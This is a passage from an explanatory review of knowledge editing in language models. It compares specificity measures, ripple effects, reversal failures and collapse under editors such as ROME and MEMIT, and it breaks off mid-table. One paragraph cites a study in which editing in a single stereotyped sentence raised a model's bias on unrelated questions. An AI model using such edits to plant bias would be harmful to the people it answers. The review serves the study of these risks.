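
On zsRE, the model scored only three points higher on facts it knew than on facts it did not. About two-thirds of its total score came from questions it had answered differently from the dataset, so the score is a poor measure of whether an edit preserved knowledge. CounterFact is a better measure, although the model still passed 81.2 percent of the tests on facts it did not state correctly. Some of those passes may reflect partial knowledge, as when a model ranks the right answer second.

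### Comparing the model with itself

Liu and colleagues propose a measure that needs no stored answer. They take the $k$ tokens that the unedited model considers most likely to follow a question, and count how many are still among the top $k$ after the edit:

$$\text{overlap}_k(q) = \frac{|S_k(q,\theta) \cap S_k(q,\theta^*)|}{k}$$

Here $S_k(q,\theta)$ is the set of top tokens for question $q$ before the edit, and $S_k(q,\theta^*)$ is the set afterwards. If four of the top five tokens are the same, the overlap is 80 percent. With $k = 1$, the measure shows whether the most likely next token has changed. They also report the KL divergence, which covers the probabilities of all tokens. ROME uses the same $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ to limit essence drift.

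One comparison of specificity measures used 2,000 MEMIT edits made in a single batch and varied $\lambda$, which sets how strongly MEMIT protects old keys. A good specificity measure should give clearly better scores when the protection is stronger.

| $\lambda$ | CounterFact, two candidates | CounterFact, same top token | zsRE, token score | zsRE, same top token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 89.3% | 100% | 38.5% | 100% |
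| 1,500,000 | 89.7% | 95.4% | 39.4% | 82.6% |
| 150,000 | 89.2% | 86.5% | 42.2% | 56.0% |
| 15,000 (usual) | 87.7% | 76.8% | 43.4% | 43.6% |
| 1,500 | 87.2% | 74.3% | 43.1% | 38.4% |
| 150 | 87.1% | 74.1% | 42.9% | 29.4% |

The two-candidate score hardly changed across a ten-thousandfold change in $\lambda$. The token score on zsRE was misleading, since every edited model scored higher than the unedited one. This gain more likely reflects a change in answer style than better knowledge of unrelated facts. The 2,000 edits all had short answers, which may have led the model to answer other questions just as briefly, matching the style of the dataset.

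If so, the new measure is also flawed, because a model that used to begin with "The actor was" and now begins with "Hugo" has changed its top token without losing the fact. The overlap of 43.6 percent on zsRE therefore does not mean that MEMIT damaged more than half of the unrelated facts. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the measure covers only the next token.

Which editors look safe depends on the measure. These are eight of the ten editors that Liu and colleagues compared on zsRE, again after 2,000 edits in one batch. MEMIT's overlap differs slightly from its value in the previous table.

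| Editor | Efficacy | Token score on unrelated questions | Rank of ten | Same top token | Rank of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdaEdit | 92.7% | 48.0% | 1 | 13.8% | 8 |
| PMET | 93.2% | 47.8% | 2 | 13.1% | 9 |
| AlphaEdit | 90.8% | 45.3% | 3 | 32.6% | 7 |
| MEMIT | 92.3% | 43.3% | 5 (tied) | 46.0% | 4 |
| RECT | 91.8% | 43.3% | 5 (tied) | 46.6% | 2 |
| EMMET | 97.0% | 42.7% | 8 | 42.7% | 6 |
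| WISE | 40.6% | 39.3% | 9 | 53.1% | 1 |
| RLEdit | 71.0% | 36.7% | 10 | 1.7% | 10 |

AdaEdit and PMET fall from the top of the list to near the bottom. AlphaEdit disturbs the model more than MEMIT does, even though its projection is meant to protect stored keys. Its overlap is also lower on CounterFact (71.2 percent against 76.8). WISE comes first mainly because it changed so little, since an editor that did nothing would have a perfect overlap. The unedited model already scored 38.1 percent on efficacy.

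Liu and colleagues argue that a trustworthy measure should rank editors similarly on both datasets. They compare the rankings using Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. $\tau$ was 0.28 for exact matches, −0.09 for the usual scores, and 0.75 to 0.97 for the before-and-after measures. This shows that the before-and-after measures detect a stable property of each editor, but a stable change of style would produce the same result.

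*Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) adopts the measure and reports a top-token overlap of 77.4 percent for MEMIT in LLaMA3-8B, close to Liu and colleagues' CounterFact figure. Broader tests can be as insensitive as the older specificity scores. Pohl and colleagues ran six general language tests on edited models, and only LAMBADA and HellaSwag showed clear differences between the editing methods.

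### Mentioning the edited fact first

The usual specificity prompts also leave out the edited subject. After an edit that changes Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue to English, CounterFact tests the neighbouring prompt "The native language of Montesquieu is". In *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models*, Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues (2023) introduced CounterFact+, which puts the edited fact first, so the prompt becomes "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English. The native language of Montesquieu is". They made one edit at a time. The table shows how often the correct answer was still more probable than the edited one.

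| Model and editor | Neighbour's prompt alone | Edited fact stated first |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, unedited | 83% | 63% |
| GPT-J, constrained fine-tuning | 79% | 54% |
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 82% | 40% |
| GPT-J, ROME | 79% | 33% |
| GPT-2 XL, unedited | 78% | 52% |
| GPT-2 XL, constrained fine-tuning | 71% | 38% |
| GPT-2 XL, MEMIT | 77% | 32% |
| GPT-2 XL, ROME | 76% | 14% |

Editing caused only part of the drop. The added sentence ends in "English", and language models tend to repeat recent words, so even the unedited GPT-J lost 20 points. But while the ROME and MEMIT versions of GPT-J were within four points of the unedited model on the ordinary prompts, they were 30 and 23 points below it on the harder ones.

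The way these editors work suggests a reason. "Montesquieu" produces its own key, which receives little of the correction, so the ordinary test shows little damage. When "Darrieux" is also in the prompt, the edited key appears and the layer returns the full new value, which strongly promotes "English". Attention can then carry that signal to the end of the prompt, even though the question is now about someone else. In a program, this would be like a call to `days_to_seconds` that changed a global variable and corrupted the next calculation.

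Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues use the term "loud facts" for edits that affect unrelated answers when the prompt mentions the edited subject. They used the ROME editing method to make a small GPT-2 model place the Louvre in Rome. When the prompt mentioned the Louvre, the model completed "Obama was born in" with "Rome", and related words such as "Vatican" also became more likely. A test that compares only two candidate answers would miss the change to "Vatican", so they also measured the KL divergence over all tokens. Stating the edited fact first made this divergence about five times as large for ROME in GPT-J and eleven times as large for MEMIT.

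Constrained fine-tuning did better on CounterFact+, but it generalizes poorly to rewordings. The experiments used models of up to 6 billion weights and did not include conversations. Still, they show that a single edit can disturb answers about other subjects, using text that could easily occur in practice. Anyone who discusses two people in one conversation might trigger the effect.

### The same person's other facts, and bias

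Tests on neighbouring subjects also don't cover other facts about the edited subject. Halevy, Sotnikova and colleagues (2024) tested such facts in *Flex Tape Can't Fix That*, a study of whether editing makes models more biased. Their dataset, SeeSaw-CF, has 3,516 edits to people's field of work, citizenship, gender, birthplace or native language. They made the edits with constrained fine-tuning, MEND and MEMIT on GPT-J, and with MEMIT on four Llama 2 and Mistral models.

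Before any gender edits, GPT-J ranked the correct field of work first for 24 percent of the people tested. This share fell to 17 percent after fine-tuning, 7 percent after MEMIT and 2 percent after MEND. Editing birthplaces with MEMIT lowered it from 22 to 12 percent. Gender edits lowered the share by 31 to 33 percentage points in Llama 2 and both Mistral models, but by only 6 in the chat version of Llama 2. MEMIT computes its key from the name alone, so this kind of damage is expected. Correcting Robert Millikan's birthplace could stop the model from identifying him as a physicist, and testing it on a different person, such as Edwin Hubble, would not reveal the damage.

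The evidence that edits harm some groups more than others is weaker. When Halevy and colleagues used MEND to change one person's citizenship in GPT-J, the model's relative confidence in other people's correct citizenship fell by 0.22 for East Asian subjects, 0.10 for Black subjects and 0.03 for white subjects. With MEMIT, it rose by 0.07 for the first two groups and fell by 0.01 for white subjects. In the four other models, many of the changes were a few thousandths or smaller, with some increases and some decreases. Two appendix tables also give opposite signs for several of the same GPT-J results by region.

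Three annotators then compared 252 pairs of short biographies that GPT-J had written before and after MEMIT edits. On a scale from −1 (the flaw is more present before the edit) to 1 (more present after), sexism averaged 0.51 for edits to gender, and xenophobia averaged 0.17 for edits to citizenship. After one edit, the model wrote that the physicist Arthur Leonard Schawlow "is a female cat". However, most gender edits changed a man to a woman, so the annotators were mostly comparing text about women with text about men. The unedited model might write about women in a similarly sexist way, and the edits would then mostly expose an existing bias. Comparing the edited biographies with the unedited model's biographies of women would have shown whether the edits themselves added sexism.

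It is also unclear how many edits it takes to cause this damage. Halevy and colleagues do not say whether they tested each edit alone, but they report making 900 edits in about five minutes, which suggests that they worked in batches. *Can Editing LLMs Inject Harm?* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2024) did study single edits, and found that inserting one stereotyped sentence about women could increase bias in answers to unrelated questions, including questions about race. But the inserted sentences were deliberately prejudiced generalizations, unlike a correction to one person's biography.

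In a later study, *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025) applied four methods of reducing bias to ten models. One of the methods, BiasEdit, changes weights. Reducing one kind of bias, such as gender bias, frequently made another kind worse or made the model less coherent. This supports the concern that such properties are hard to change separately, but the study did not repeat the SeeSaw-CF experiment or show what happens when someone edits a fact.

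### Deciding which documents to believe

Many systems give a language model documents from a search engine along with the user's question. The documents may contradict what the model learned in training, and some may be out of date or false. In the single-author preprint *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, Anand (2026) tested whether 1,000 edits change how a model handles such conflicts about unedited facts.

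Anand's main model was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and the edits came from CounterFact. The main test used 174 facts about subjects that did not appear in any edit. The unedited model had to know each of them confidently under three different prompt formats. For each fact, Anand wrote a passage that agreed with the model's answer and three that asserted a different one: as a genuine update, as a plain false claim, or with an unsupported appeal to authority. The measurement was

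$$M(q,c) = \log P(y_{\text{alt}} \mid q,c) - \log P(y_{\text{mem}} \mid q,c)$$

where $q$ is the question, $c$ is the passage, $y_{\text{mem}}$ is the answer the model remembers and $y_{\text{alt}}$ is the other answer. A large positive margin means that the model strongly favours the alternative, and a large negative one means that it strongly favours its memory.

After 1,000 MEMIT edits, the margins for plain false claims varied less from fact to fact, with a standard deviation 38 percent smaller than before. A cautious form of LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains small added matrices, reduced the standard deviation by 36 percent. Reduced variation is not necessarily harmful, so Anand also calculated a risk-coverage curve. The curve shows a system's error rate when it answers only the quarter of questions with the largest margins, then half, then three-quarters, and so on. The area under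 the curve is small if the model's most confident decisions are mostly right.

Two kinds of control help separate the effect of editing from general damage. One adds random noise to the layers an editor changes, with the same overall size as the editor's changes. The other increases the noise in five steps until the model is badly impaired.

| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct after | MMLU | Perplexity | Increase in area under the curve |
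|---|---|---|---|
| No edits | 62.75% | 9.80 | 0 |
| Random noise of matched size | 62.50% | 9.90 | 0.005 |
| 1,000 cautious LoRA edits | 62.75% | 28.96 | 0.107 |
| 1,000 MEMIT edits | 60.50% | 11.49 | 0.102 |
| The strongest random noise | 37.25% | 25.97 | 0.088 |

Noise of the same size as the edits had almost no effect, so the direction of the edits matters and not just their size. Among the quarter of decisions with the largest margins, the edits raised the error rate from 21.7 to 34.2 percent, with little or no sign of this in the MMLU score. A system that used the model's confidence to decide when to answer would therefore become less reliable on the decisions that appeared safest.

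Anand treats the LoRA result as the cleanest because MMLU did not change, but perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting ordinary text, nearly tripled. Random noise that raised perplexity almost as much caused most of the same harm, so it is hard to attribute the LoRA result specifically to editing facts. The MMLU scores are also all multiples of 0.25 percentage points, which suggests that the test had only 400 questions, so it could miss a small loss of ability.

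The result for MEMIT, the locate-and-edit method of the two, is more convincing. The edited model's perplexity rose only slightly. Random noise lowered MMLU to 56.5 percent, compared with 60.5 for MEMIT, but left the variation in the margins almost unchanged. The effect was similar when Anand applied the same edits in a different order.

Anand then reapplied parts of MEMIT's weight change to the original model. Changing only one of the five edited layers had almost no effect on the variation in the margins, while changing any four still produced about half of the full effect. A reviewer who checked the layers one at a time would therefore have found nothing wrong.

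In a test with real document retrieval, accuracy fell from 59.2 percent before editing to 45.4 percent after the MEMIT edits and 47.1 percent after the LoRA edits. The collection contained a correct document, an outdated one and a deliberately misleading one for every fact, along with 600 irrelevant documents shared by all the questions. For each question, retrieval returned all three competing documents, and every model received the same three. This made it a stress test, and the loss would probably be smaller with ordinary search results.

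The size of the effect is uncertain outside Qwen. In Mistral-7B, Anand ran the LoRA edits in three different orders, and the area under the curve rose by 0.047, 0.090 and 0.149. There is no usable evidence from Mistral for MEMIT or AlphaEdit, because MEMIT damaged the model's general abilities too severely and Anand had no AlphaEdit settings for it. A check with zsRE facts in Qwen found an effect in the same direction but used only 66 questions. Anand also estimated MEMIT's table of old keys from 20,000 samples instead of the usual 100,000, which may have weakened its protection of existing knowledge.

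The measurement also can't reliably identify which answers have become untrustworthy. After the LoRA edits, a fact's margin predicted fairly well whether the model would get it wrong in the retrieval test. After the MEMIT edits, the margin predicted failures barely better than chance, and worse than the model's confidence before editing did. A failing software test usually shows which function broke, but a developer using this measurement would know only that the model as a whole had become worse at judging documents.

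## Do the consequences of an edited fact follow?

When a fact is edited, the facts that depend on it should change too. In source code this usually happens without extra work, because everything that refers to a constant by name, such as the length of a day in seconds, uses the corrected value. The patch misses only copies. If a colleague multiplied the faulty 84,600 by seven and typed 592,200 into another file, that number remains and is inconsistent with the corrected constant.

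A language model may store many related facts separately instead of deriving one from another. Its training text may state both who employs a person and which city the person works in. Next-word prediction rewards the model for getting each fact right, whether or not it infers the city from the employer. Editing the employer could then leave the city unchanged.

### One changed employer

*MQuAKE* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2023) uses a chain of facts about the film *WALL-E*. Andrew Stanton created it, Pixar employs him, and Pixar is based in Emeryville. Suppose an editor changes Stanton's employer to the University of Glasgow.

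| Question | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Who employs Andrew Stanton? | Pixar | University of Glasgow |
| In which city does Andrew Stanton's employer have its headquarters? | Emeryville | Glasgow |
| Are Andrew Stanton and the university's lecturers colleagues? | No | Yes |
| In which city does the employer of *WALL-E*'s creator have its headquarters? | Emeryville | Glasgow |
| Which film director works for the University of Glasgow? | No known answer | Andrew Stanton |
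| Who created *WALL-E*? | Andrew Stanton | Andrew Stanton |

ROME and MEMIT would attach a new value to the key for "Andrew Stanton", chosen to produce the words "University of Glasgow". The search for that value does not optimize for correct answers to questions about a city or a colleague. Two of the questions, about *WALL-E*'s creator and about the university's film director, do not contain Stanton's name, so the model may never produce that key when it reads them.

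### Six tests of ripple effects

*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) presents RippleEdits, a benchmark that measures such changes. One of its examples gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe.

| Test | What a correct edit does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Logical generalization | Changes facts that follow by a rule | Carminowe now has Prince as a sibling |
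| Compositionality I | Carries over to facts about the new answer | The professions of Prince's siblings now include Carminowe's |
| Compositionality II | Works when the question only describes the subject | The founder of Paisley Park Records has the new sibling |
| Subject aliasing | Works under the subject's other names | Prince Roger Nelson has the new sibling |
| Preservation | Keeps other correct answers to the same question | Tyka Nelson is still Prince's sibling |
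| Relation specificity | Keeps other facts about the subject | Prince's mother stays the same |

The benchmark's statistics list 4,000 edits, although its abstract gives 5,000. Half are facts that people had recently added to the database Wikidata. The other half are false answers, split evenly between random subjects and popular ones. Each edit has about 19 to 27 test questions on average. Cohen and colleagues scored only edits that had worked and questions the model had answered correctly beforehand, so a low score does not simply reflect a failed edit or missing knowledge.

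Across models and subsets, the weight editors averaged 38 to 66 percent. These averages flatter the editors, because subject aliasing never scored below 86.8 percent. The results for GPT-2 XL on four harder tests are lower:

| Editor | Logical generalization | Compositionality I | Compositionality II | Relation specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEND | 39.1% | 17.0% | 13.6% | 34.4% |
| ROME | 26.5% | 37.9% | 37.7% | 37.6% |
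| MEMIT | 29.0% | 35.3% | 39.1% | 39.1% |

ROME did better in larger models, but popular subjects remained difficult. In GPT-J, its score on logical generalization was 53.8 percent for random subjects and 5.5 percent for popular ones. Cohen and colleagues suggest this is because an edit to a popular subject affects more facts. They call the number of affected facts the edit's severity.

Stating the new fact in the prompt worked better than changing the weights. The researchers put "Imagine that" and the new fact before each question. Averaged over the three subsets, this scored 29 points higher than ROME in the 7-billion-weight LLaMA and more than 10 points higher in the 20-billion-weight GPT-NeoX. GPT-3 averaged between 78 and 90 percent with such prompts, but only 31 to 69 percent on logical generalization, partly because it often declined to answer.

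Cohen and colleagues examined 200 failures of ROME in LLaMA. The model gave the old answer in 20.5 percent of them, replied with something like "unknown" in 45 percent, and produced a wrong name or unrelated text in the rest. In most of these cases, the edit had disturbed the dependent fact without correcting it. A program with an outdated copy of a value would have returned the old value every time.

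### Questions that take several steps

MQuAKE tests longer chains, with questions that each require two to four facts in sequence. It has 9,218 questions based on invented changes and 1,868 based on real ones, such as a new head of government. For the invented changes, Zhong and colleagues kept only chains in which GPT-J could already recall every unedited fact. They asked each question in three wordings and counted it as correct if the model answered any of the three correctly.

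The table shows the results on a subset of 3,000 questions. The researchers tested each question separately, after making the one to four edits it required.

| GPT-J after | Recalls the edited fact | Recalls every fact in the chain | Answers the full question | Answers it with written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edits | – | 100% | 40.5% | 39.5% |
| Fine-tuning | 46.9% | 26.5% | 1.5% | 1.4% |
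| MEND | 73.2% | 60.4% | 8.0% | 11.7% |
| ROME | 88.3% | 84.6% | 7.4% | 19.9% |
| MEMIT | 96.2% | 91.3% | 7.0% | 11.8% |

Even without edits, GPT-J answered fewer than half of these questions, so part of the difficulty is combining facts, edited or not. After MEMIT edits, it could recall every fact for 91.3 percent of the chains but answered only 7.0 percent of the full questions. The model could usually state the edited facts when asked directly, but it mostly could not use them to answer questions that depended on them.

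Written reasoning helped, especially after ROME edits, perhaps because of how the edits work. Once the model has written that Andrew Stanton created *WALL-E*, his name is in the text and the edited key can appear. Without this step, the model has to identify him internally, and it may do so only after the layer that contains the edit. If so, the position of the edited fact in the chain should matter. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) separates 240 two-step questions in which GPT-J needs the edited fact for the first step from 359 in which it needs it for the second.

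Current reasoning models write out many intermediate steps before they answer, so they might use edits better than GPT-J did. The MQuAKE results give limited reason to expect this, since written reasoning recovered only about half of the unedited model's score with ROME and less with the other editors.

Models can follow a changed chain of facts when the prompt shows them how. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *RIPPLECOT*, gave Vicuna-7B the new fact along with five worked examples of step-by-step answers. It answered 87.3 percent of the questions about invented changes, compared with 20.6 percent when given the fact alone and 12.2 percent after ROME edits. The examples came from MQuAKE itself, so they also taught the model the form of the test. Real changes were no easier for locate-and-edit methods in the same paper, where GPT-J scored 11.3 percent after ROME edits and 4.8 percent after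 MEMIT edits.

### The same fact in reverse

A reversed question can be answered from the edited fact alone. If Paris is the capital of England, the capital of England is Paris. Earlier research found that language models trained on "A is B" often cannot answer questions that start from B, a failure known as the reversal curse. Xu, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Reversal Curse in Model Editing*, tested whether edits have the same weakness.

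Reversed questions can have more than one right answer. After an edit that makes Kafka the author of a book, the model could still correctly complete "Kafka has written" with *The Castle*. For such relations, Xu and colleagues asked the model to judge a statement instead of completing it. They used open questions only where the reversed answer is unique and the unedited model already knew the original fact in reverse, such as that London is the capital of England.

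Researchers tested nine editing methods on five models. After AlphaEdit edited the 8-billion-parameter LLaMA-3, the model gave the correct answer 98.45 percent of the time when asked about the new fact in its original direction and 0.88 percent of the time when asked in reverse. An editor that puts new facts in the prompt reached 51.78 percent in reverse. Most weight editors did not even raise the probability of the correct reversed answer.

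The test is hard because the reversed answer has to displace one the model already knows. "Which film director works for the University of Glasgow?" has no known answer to displace and might be easier, but an edit that did not raise the probability of the right answer would not help there either. This result would be expected if the editor changes the value for "Paris" and the reversed question retrieves the value for "England".

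*Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) cites findings that reversals fail even in masked diffusion models, which can in principle predict either name from the other because they fill in blanks anywhere in a text. It explains that an edit fitted to one key may not activate when the question starts from the other side. Its method, Multi-View Edit, computes keys from both sides of the statement and installs both.

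In *Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) examine whether the way a model represents relations explains why edits fail to spread to related facts. In a bilinear representation, a relation acts roughly like a matrix that links the vectors of two entities, so the same matrix can serve in both directions. Training on a dataset of relational facts produced such representations. Edits to models that had them carried over to reversed and dependent facts, but edits to models without them did not. If the finding holds for general-purpose models, how well an edit spreads depends partly on how the model was trained before the edit.

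### Editing the consequences one by one

Another approach is to work out the dependent facts and edit those as well. Dong, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *ChainEdit*, automated this in four steps:

1. They searched Wikidata for rules that connect relations. For example, a person's mother is usually the spouse of the person's father.
2. They asked the language model whether each rule generally holds, and kept about 180 rules.
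3. For each edit, they applied the matching rules and asked the model for any missing fact. If Alice's father becomes Carol, they ask who Carol's spouse is. If the model answers "Mary", the rule makes Mary Alice's mother.
4. They edited the original fact and the derived ones together.

These are the results on RippleEdits for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The multi-step column combines the two compositionality tests.

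| Editor | Edit works | Logical generalization | Multi-step questions | Other facts about the subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 99.8% | 18.6% | 34.3% | 38.0% |
| MEMIT with ChainEdit | 90.0% | 58.7% | 37.4% | 41.9% |
| MEMIT-Merge | 98.8% | 19.3% | 33.2% | 40.1% |
| MEMIT-Merge with ChainEdit | 98.2% | 61.5% | 39.5% | 39.6% |

Logical generalization tripled, but MEMIT's original edits failed more often because MEMIT uses a single key for Alice, which makes the edits to her father and mother interfere with each other. MEMIT-Merge, a variant designed for several edits to one subject, avoided most of the added failures.

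ChainEdit improves results, but the gain depends on having the right rules. Dong and colleagues looked for rules about the relations that RippleEdits tests, and both the rules and the test questions come from Wikidata. Multi-step questions, which the rules cover less directly, improved by only three to six points.

Dong and colleagues also checked whether missing knowledge explained the low scores of ordinary edits. When they kept only questions whose intermediate facts the model knew, MEMIT-Merge still scored only 19.5 percent on logical generalization without ChainEdit, compared with 71.0 percent with it. Without ChainEdit, the model had the facts it needed but usually did not connect them to the edit.

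Using ChainEdit is like searching source code for every place where someone typed 592,200 and replacing each one. This works as long as a rule leads to every copy. Dong and colleagues warn that the number of edits may grow exponentially as the set of rules expands.

### Why an edit reaches some facts and not others

Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, explain the uneven results by how much two facts depend on the same weights. For a question $q_x$ with answer $a_x$, the gradient shows how a small change to each weight would alter the probability of that answer. Their measure, GradSim, compares the gradients of the edited fact $x$ and a related fact $y$:

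$$\text{GradSim}(x,y) = \cos\big(\nabla_\theta P_\theta(a_x \mid q_x),\ \nabla_\theta P_\theta(a_y \mid q_y)\big)$$

A model with two weights illustrates GradSim. Suppose the gradient for the edited fact is $(3, 4)$. Moving the weights by one thousandth of this, $(0.003, 0.004)$, raises the probability of the fact's answer by about $0.009 + 0.016 = 0.025$. If the related fact's gradient is $(4, 3)$, the same step raises the probability of its answer by about $0.012 + 0.012 = 0.024$, and the GradSim is 0.96. If the related fact's gradient is $(4, -3)$, the two contributions cancel, so the step has almost no effect on that answer, and the GradSim is 0. Real edits are larger and do not follow the gradient exactly, so the calculation is only a guide.

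Qin and colleagues tested ROME and MEMIT on RippleEdits with GPT-2 XL and Llama 2. GradSim correlated with success on related facts, with a correlation as high as 0.85 in one comparison, but not significantly on the two tests where facts should stay the same. The points in the main results formed two clusters, which the researchers attribute to successful and unsuccessful edits. Two well-separated clusters can produce a high correlation even if GradSim predicts little within each one. The researchers also say they have shown a correlation, not a cause.

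Their examples still help to explain particular failures. After an edit made Leonardo DiCaprio a citizen of Syria, models tended to answer "Syria" when asked what language he speaks. For that question, "Syria" had a higher gradient similarity to the edit than the correct answer, "Arabic". ROME's use of one key per subject would lead to the same mistake. Edits made in one language often failed when the researchers asked about them in another. In Baichuan, a model for Chinese and English, they found similarities close to zero between the Chinese and English versions of a fact. High similarity can also spread an edit to sentences that should not receive it, as with the negated prompts discussed earlier.

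GradSim concerns single pairs of facts. In *Representation Shattering in Transformers*, Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) argue that an edit can also damage the structure a model uses to infer many facts. To study this, they built an artificial world in which they knew every fact.

The world has 2,048 entities, arranged in three separate rings with a different random order in each. For each ring, eight relations link an entity to its neighbours one to four steps away, clockwise or anticlockwise. The researchers trained a small two-layer transformer on random walks through these links. It recalled 94 to 99 percent of the facts, depending on the ring, and answered many questions that combined two relations in ways it had not seen. When the researchers plotted the model's hidden states, the entities formed a ring, so the model had apparently learned the arrangement as well as the separate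 links.

They then used ROME to give one entity a false neighbour, one to four steps away from the true one. To measure the damage to the ring, they compared the distances between all pairs of entities before and after:

$$R = \frac{\|D_{\text{after}} - D_{\text{before}}\|}{\|D_{\text{before}}\|}$$

Each $D$ is a table of these distances, and $R$ would be zero if every distance stayed the same. The following results are for a ring that ROME was meant to leave alone:

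| Steps between old and new answer | Distortion $R$ | Change in recall | Change on combined questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.80 | −1.9 points | −5.3 points |
| 2 | 20.84 | −66.7 points | −71.2 points |
| 3 | 25.32 | −75.5 points | −78.7 points |
| 4 | 27.28 | −75.4 points | −78.9 points |

Moving to the adjacent entity did little harm, but moving two steps destroyed most of the model's knowledge. Even edits that corrected real mistakes lowered recall by about 22 points on average. Nishi and colleagues call the distortion "representation shattering".

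A single ROME edit does less damage in large models, usually leaving most tested facts intact. But the pattern reappeared in Llama 3 8B Instruct, where the months of the year also form a ring. Nishi and colleagues used MEMIT to insert 36 false answers to questions such as which month comes eight months after January. They replaced the correct answer with a month one, two or three places earlier. The larger the error, the more the ring lost its shape and the lower the model scored on a general reasoning test.

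The size of the weight change may explain some of the harm attributed to distance. A new answer far from the old one probably needs a larger change, which could do more harm whatever the shape of the representation. Random changes of matched size, like those in Anand's experiment, would help separate the effects of size and distance. Nishi and colleagues consider their evidence strong support for a causal link but do not claim a formal proof.

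### Which facts should change?

All these tests require someone to know which facts an edit should change. In *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) argue that this is often undetermined. They treat editing as a case of belief revision, the philosophical question of how a rational person should adjust their beliefs to new information, and list twelve unsolved problems.

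Several problems with editing facts concern what a correct result would be. If a model is edited to say that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots, both could be American, both Canadian, or both something else, and the edit does not settle which. The right conclusion can also depend on background beliefs, so two rational people may draw different conclusions from the same fact. Extreme edits are even harder because nobody can list everything else that would be true if, for example, the moon were made of cheese, although such edits would be a good test of how far people can control a model.

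This problem arises in ChainEdit with family relations. If Alice becomes Carol's sister, one rule requires them to have the same father, but either woman's father could be changed to match the other's. Both updates are logical, but they cannot both be right. Dong and colleagues record both options in the rule so that a user can choose.

A second group of problems concerns benchmarks. If a model learns that a newly discovered species is a vertebrate, the probability it assigns to the species being venomous should change, but experts may disagree about how much. Hase and colleagues also object to testing with falsehoods. They cite earlier evidence that inserting a false fact is easier than correcting a real mistake, so the usual tests would overstate how well editing works.

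The remaining problems concern whether language models have beliefs to revise. A model trained on many writers may imitate different people in different contexts, so it is unclear whose belief an edit changes. Training also rewards a model for predicting fixed text, which puts little pressure on it to learn how to revise one belief in light of another. There may therefore be no revision process for a few optimization steps on a single sentence to trigger.

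### A test against an ideal reasoner

Hase and colleagues avoided the disagreement over correct answers by building a world in which probability theory supplies them. They generated a text of 204 million tokens from altered Wikidata facts and made some properties depend on others. A person's school, for example, affects their likely occupation. They trained a transformer with 83 million weights on this text, and fitted a Bayesian model to the same data to serve as the ideal reasoner. For a dependent property $o_d$ of a subject $s$, the Bayesian model averages over the possible values $o_u$ of the property it depends on:

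$$p(o_d \mid s) = \sum_{o_u} p(o_d \mid o_u)\, p(o_u \mid s)$$

Suppose 60 percent of the people from one school become politicians, compared with 5 percent from another. If new evidence makes it 95 percent likely that someone attended the first school and 5 percent likely that they attended the second, the probability that they are a politician is $0.95 \times 0.60 + 0.05 \times 0.05$, or about 57 percent. An edit to the person's school should also move the model's probability that they are a politician to that figure.

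The researchers edited the transformer with a rank-one form of LoRA, applied to the same kind of matrix that ROME changes. The table shows how often the transformer agreed with the ideal reasoner, counting only edits that changed the ideal reasoner's answer about the dependent property.

| Question | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| The edited property | 90% | 100% |
| The dependent property of the same subject | 97% | 1% |
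| The edited property of another subject | 91% | 90% |
| The dependent property of another subject | 98% | 98% |

One edit changed the school of a woman named Grace Stone Coates. This should have changed her most likely occupation from Hollywood producer to politician, but the transformer did not make the inference. It had also memorized sentences ending in "is true", apparently without learning what those words mean. After the edit, it did not treat the sentence stating her new school as true.

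The transformer was small, and its probabilities for logically related sentences were inconsistent before any edit, so the editor was not the only cause of the inconsistency. A larger model might do better, as Hase and colleagues acknowledge. The training text also stated many people's occupations, so the transformer could memorize them without learning to infer them from schools. Each occupation would then be a separate copy, like the 592,200 in the other file.

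### Would narrower edits avoid the problem?

Pinter and Elhadad (2023), in *Emptying the Ocean with a Spoon*, argue that direct editing "cannot be trusted as a systematic remedy" for the factual errors of language models. They prefer approaches with better-defined goals, such as keeping facts in a separate store that the model consults. Hase and colleagues disagree about the remedy. They consider research on editing necessary because people will need to control individual beliefs in deployed models.

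One can reply to both papers that most practical corrections have far fewer consequences than making the moon out of cheese. Cohen and colleagues' idea of severity supports this. Moving Rome from Italy to France would change the country of the Colosseum, the language of the city and much else, while giving Prince a sibling affects only a few facts. It also helps if the correction is true, as when an editor fixes Robert Millikan's profession, because reference books already contain the right answers to the related questions. News can leave related questions open. A report that Andrew Stanton has changed employers would not show whether he has moved house, but a model could reasonably answer that it does not know.

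This reply answers the objection that the right answer is undetermined, but it does not explain the failures in the experiments. The capital of England after the Paris edit is determined, but AlphaEdit's edits almost never produced it. The ideal reasoner's answers were exact, but the edited transformer matched only 1 percent of them. Narrow edits mainly make the list of consequences short enough for a person to write down. Someone who changes Stanton's employer could also edit the city and the reversed statement, but would miss any copy they did not think of.

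## What happens after hundreds or thousands of edits?

Thousands of patches can make a program hard to maintain, but a new patch does not by itself damage the earlier ones. Weight edits are riskier because they all change the same few matrices, and their side effects accumulate. This can cause model collapse, in which the model loses general abilities such as answering questions and writing coherent text.

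### Collapse from a single edit

The original version of ROME could ruin a model in one step. Benz and colleagues demonstrated this by making three false edits to GPT-2 XL:

| Edit | Subject | Effect on the model |
|---|---|---|
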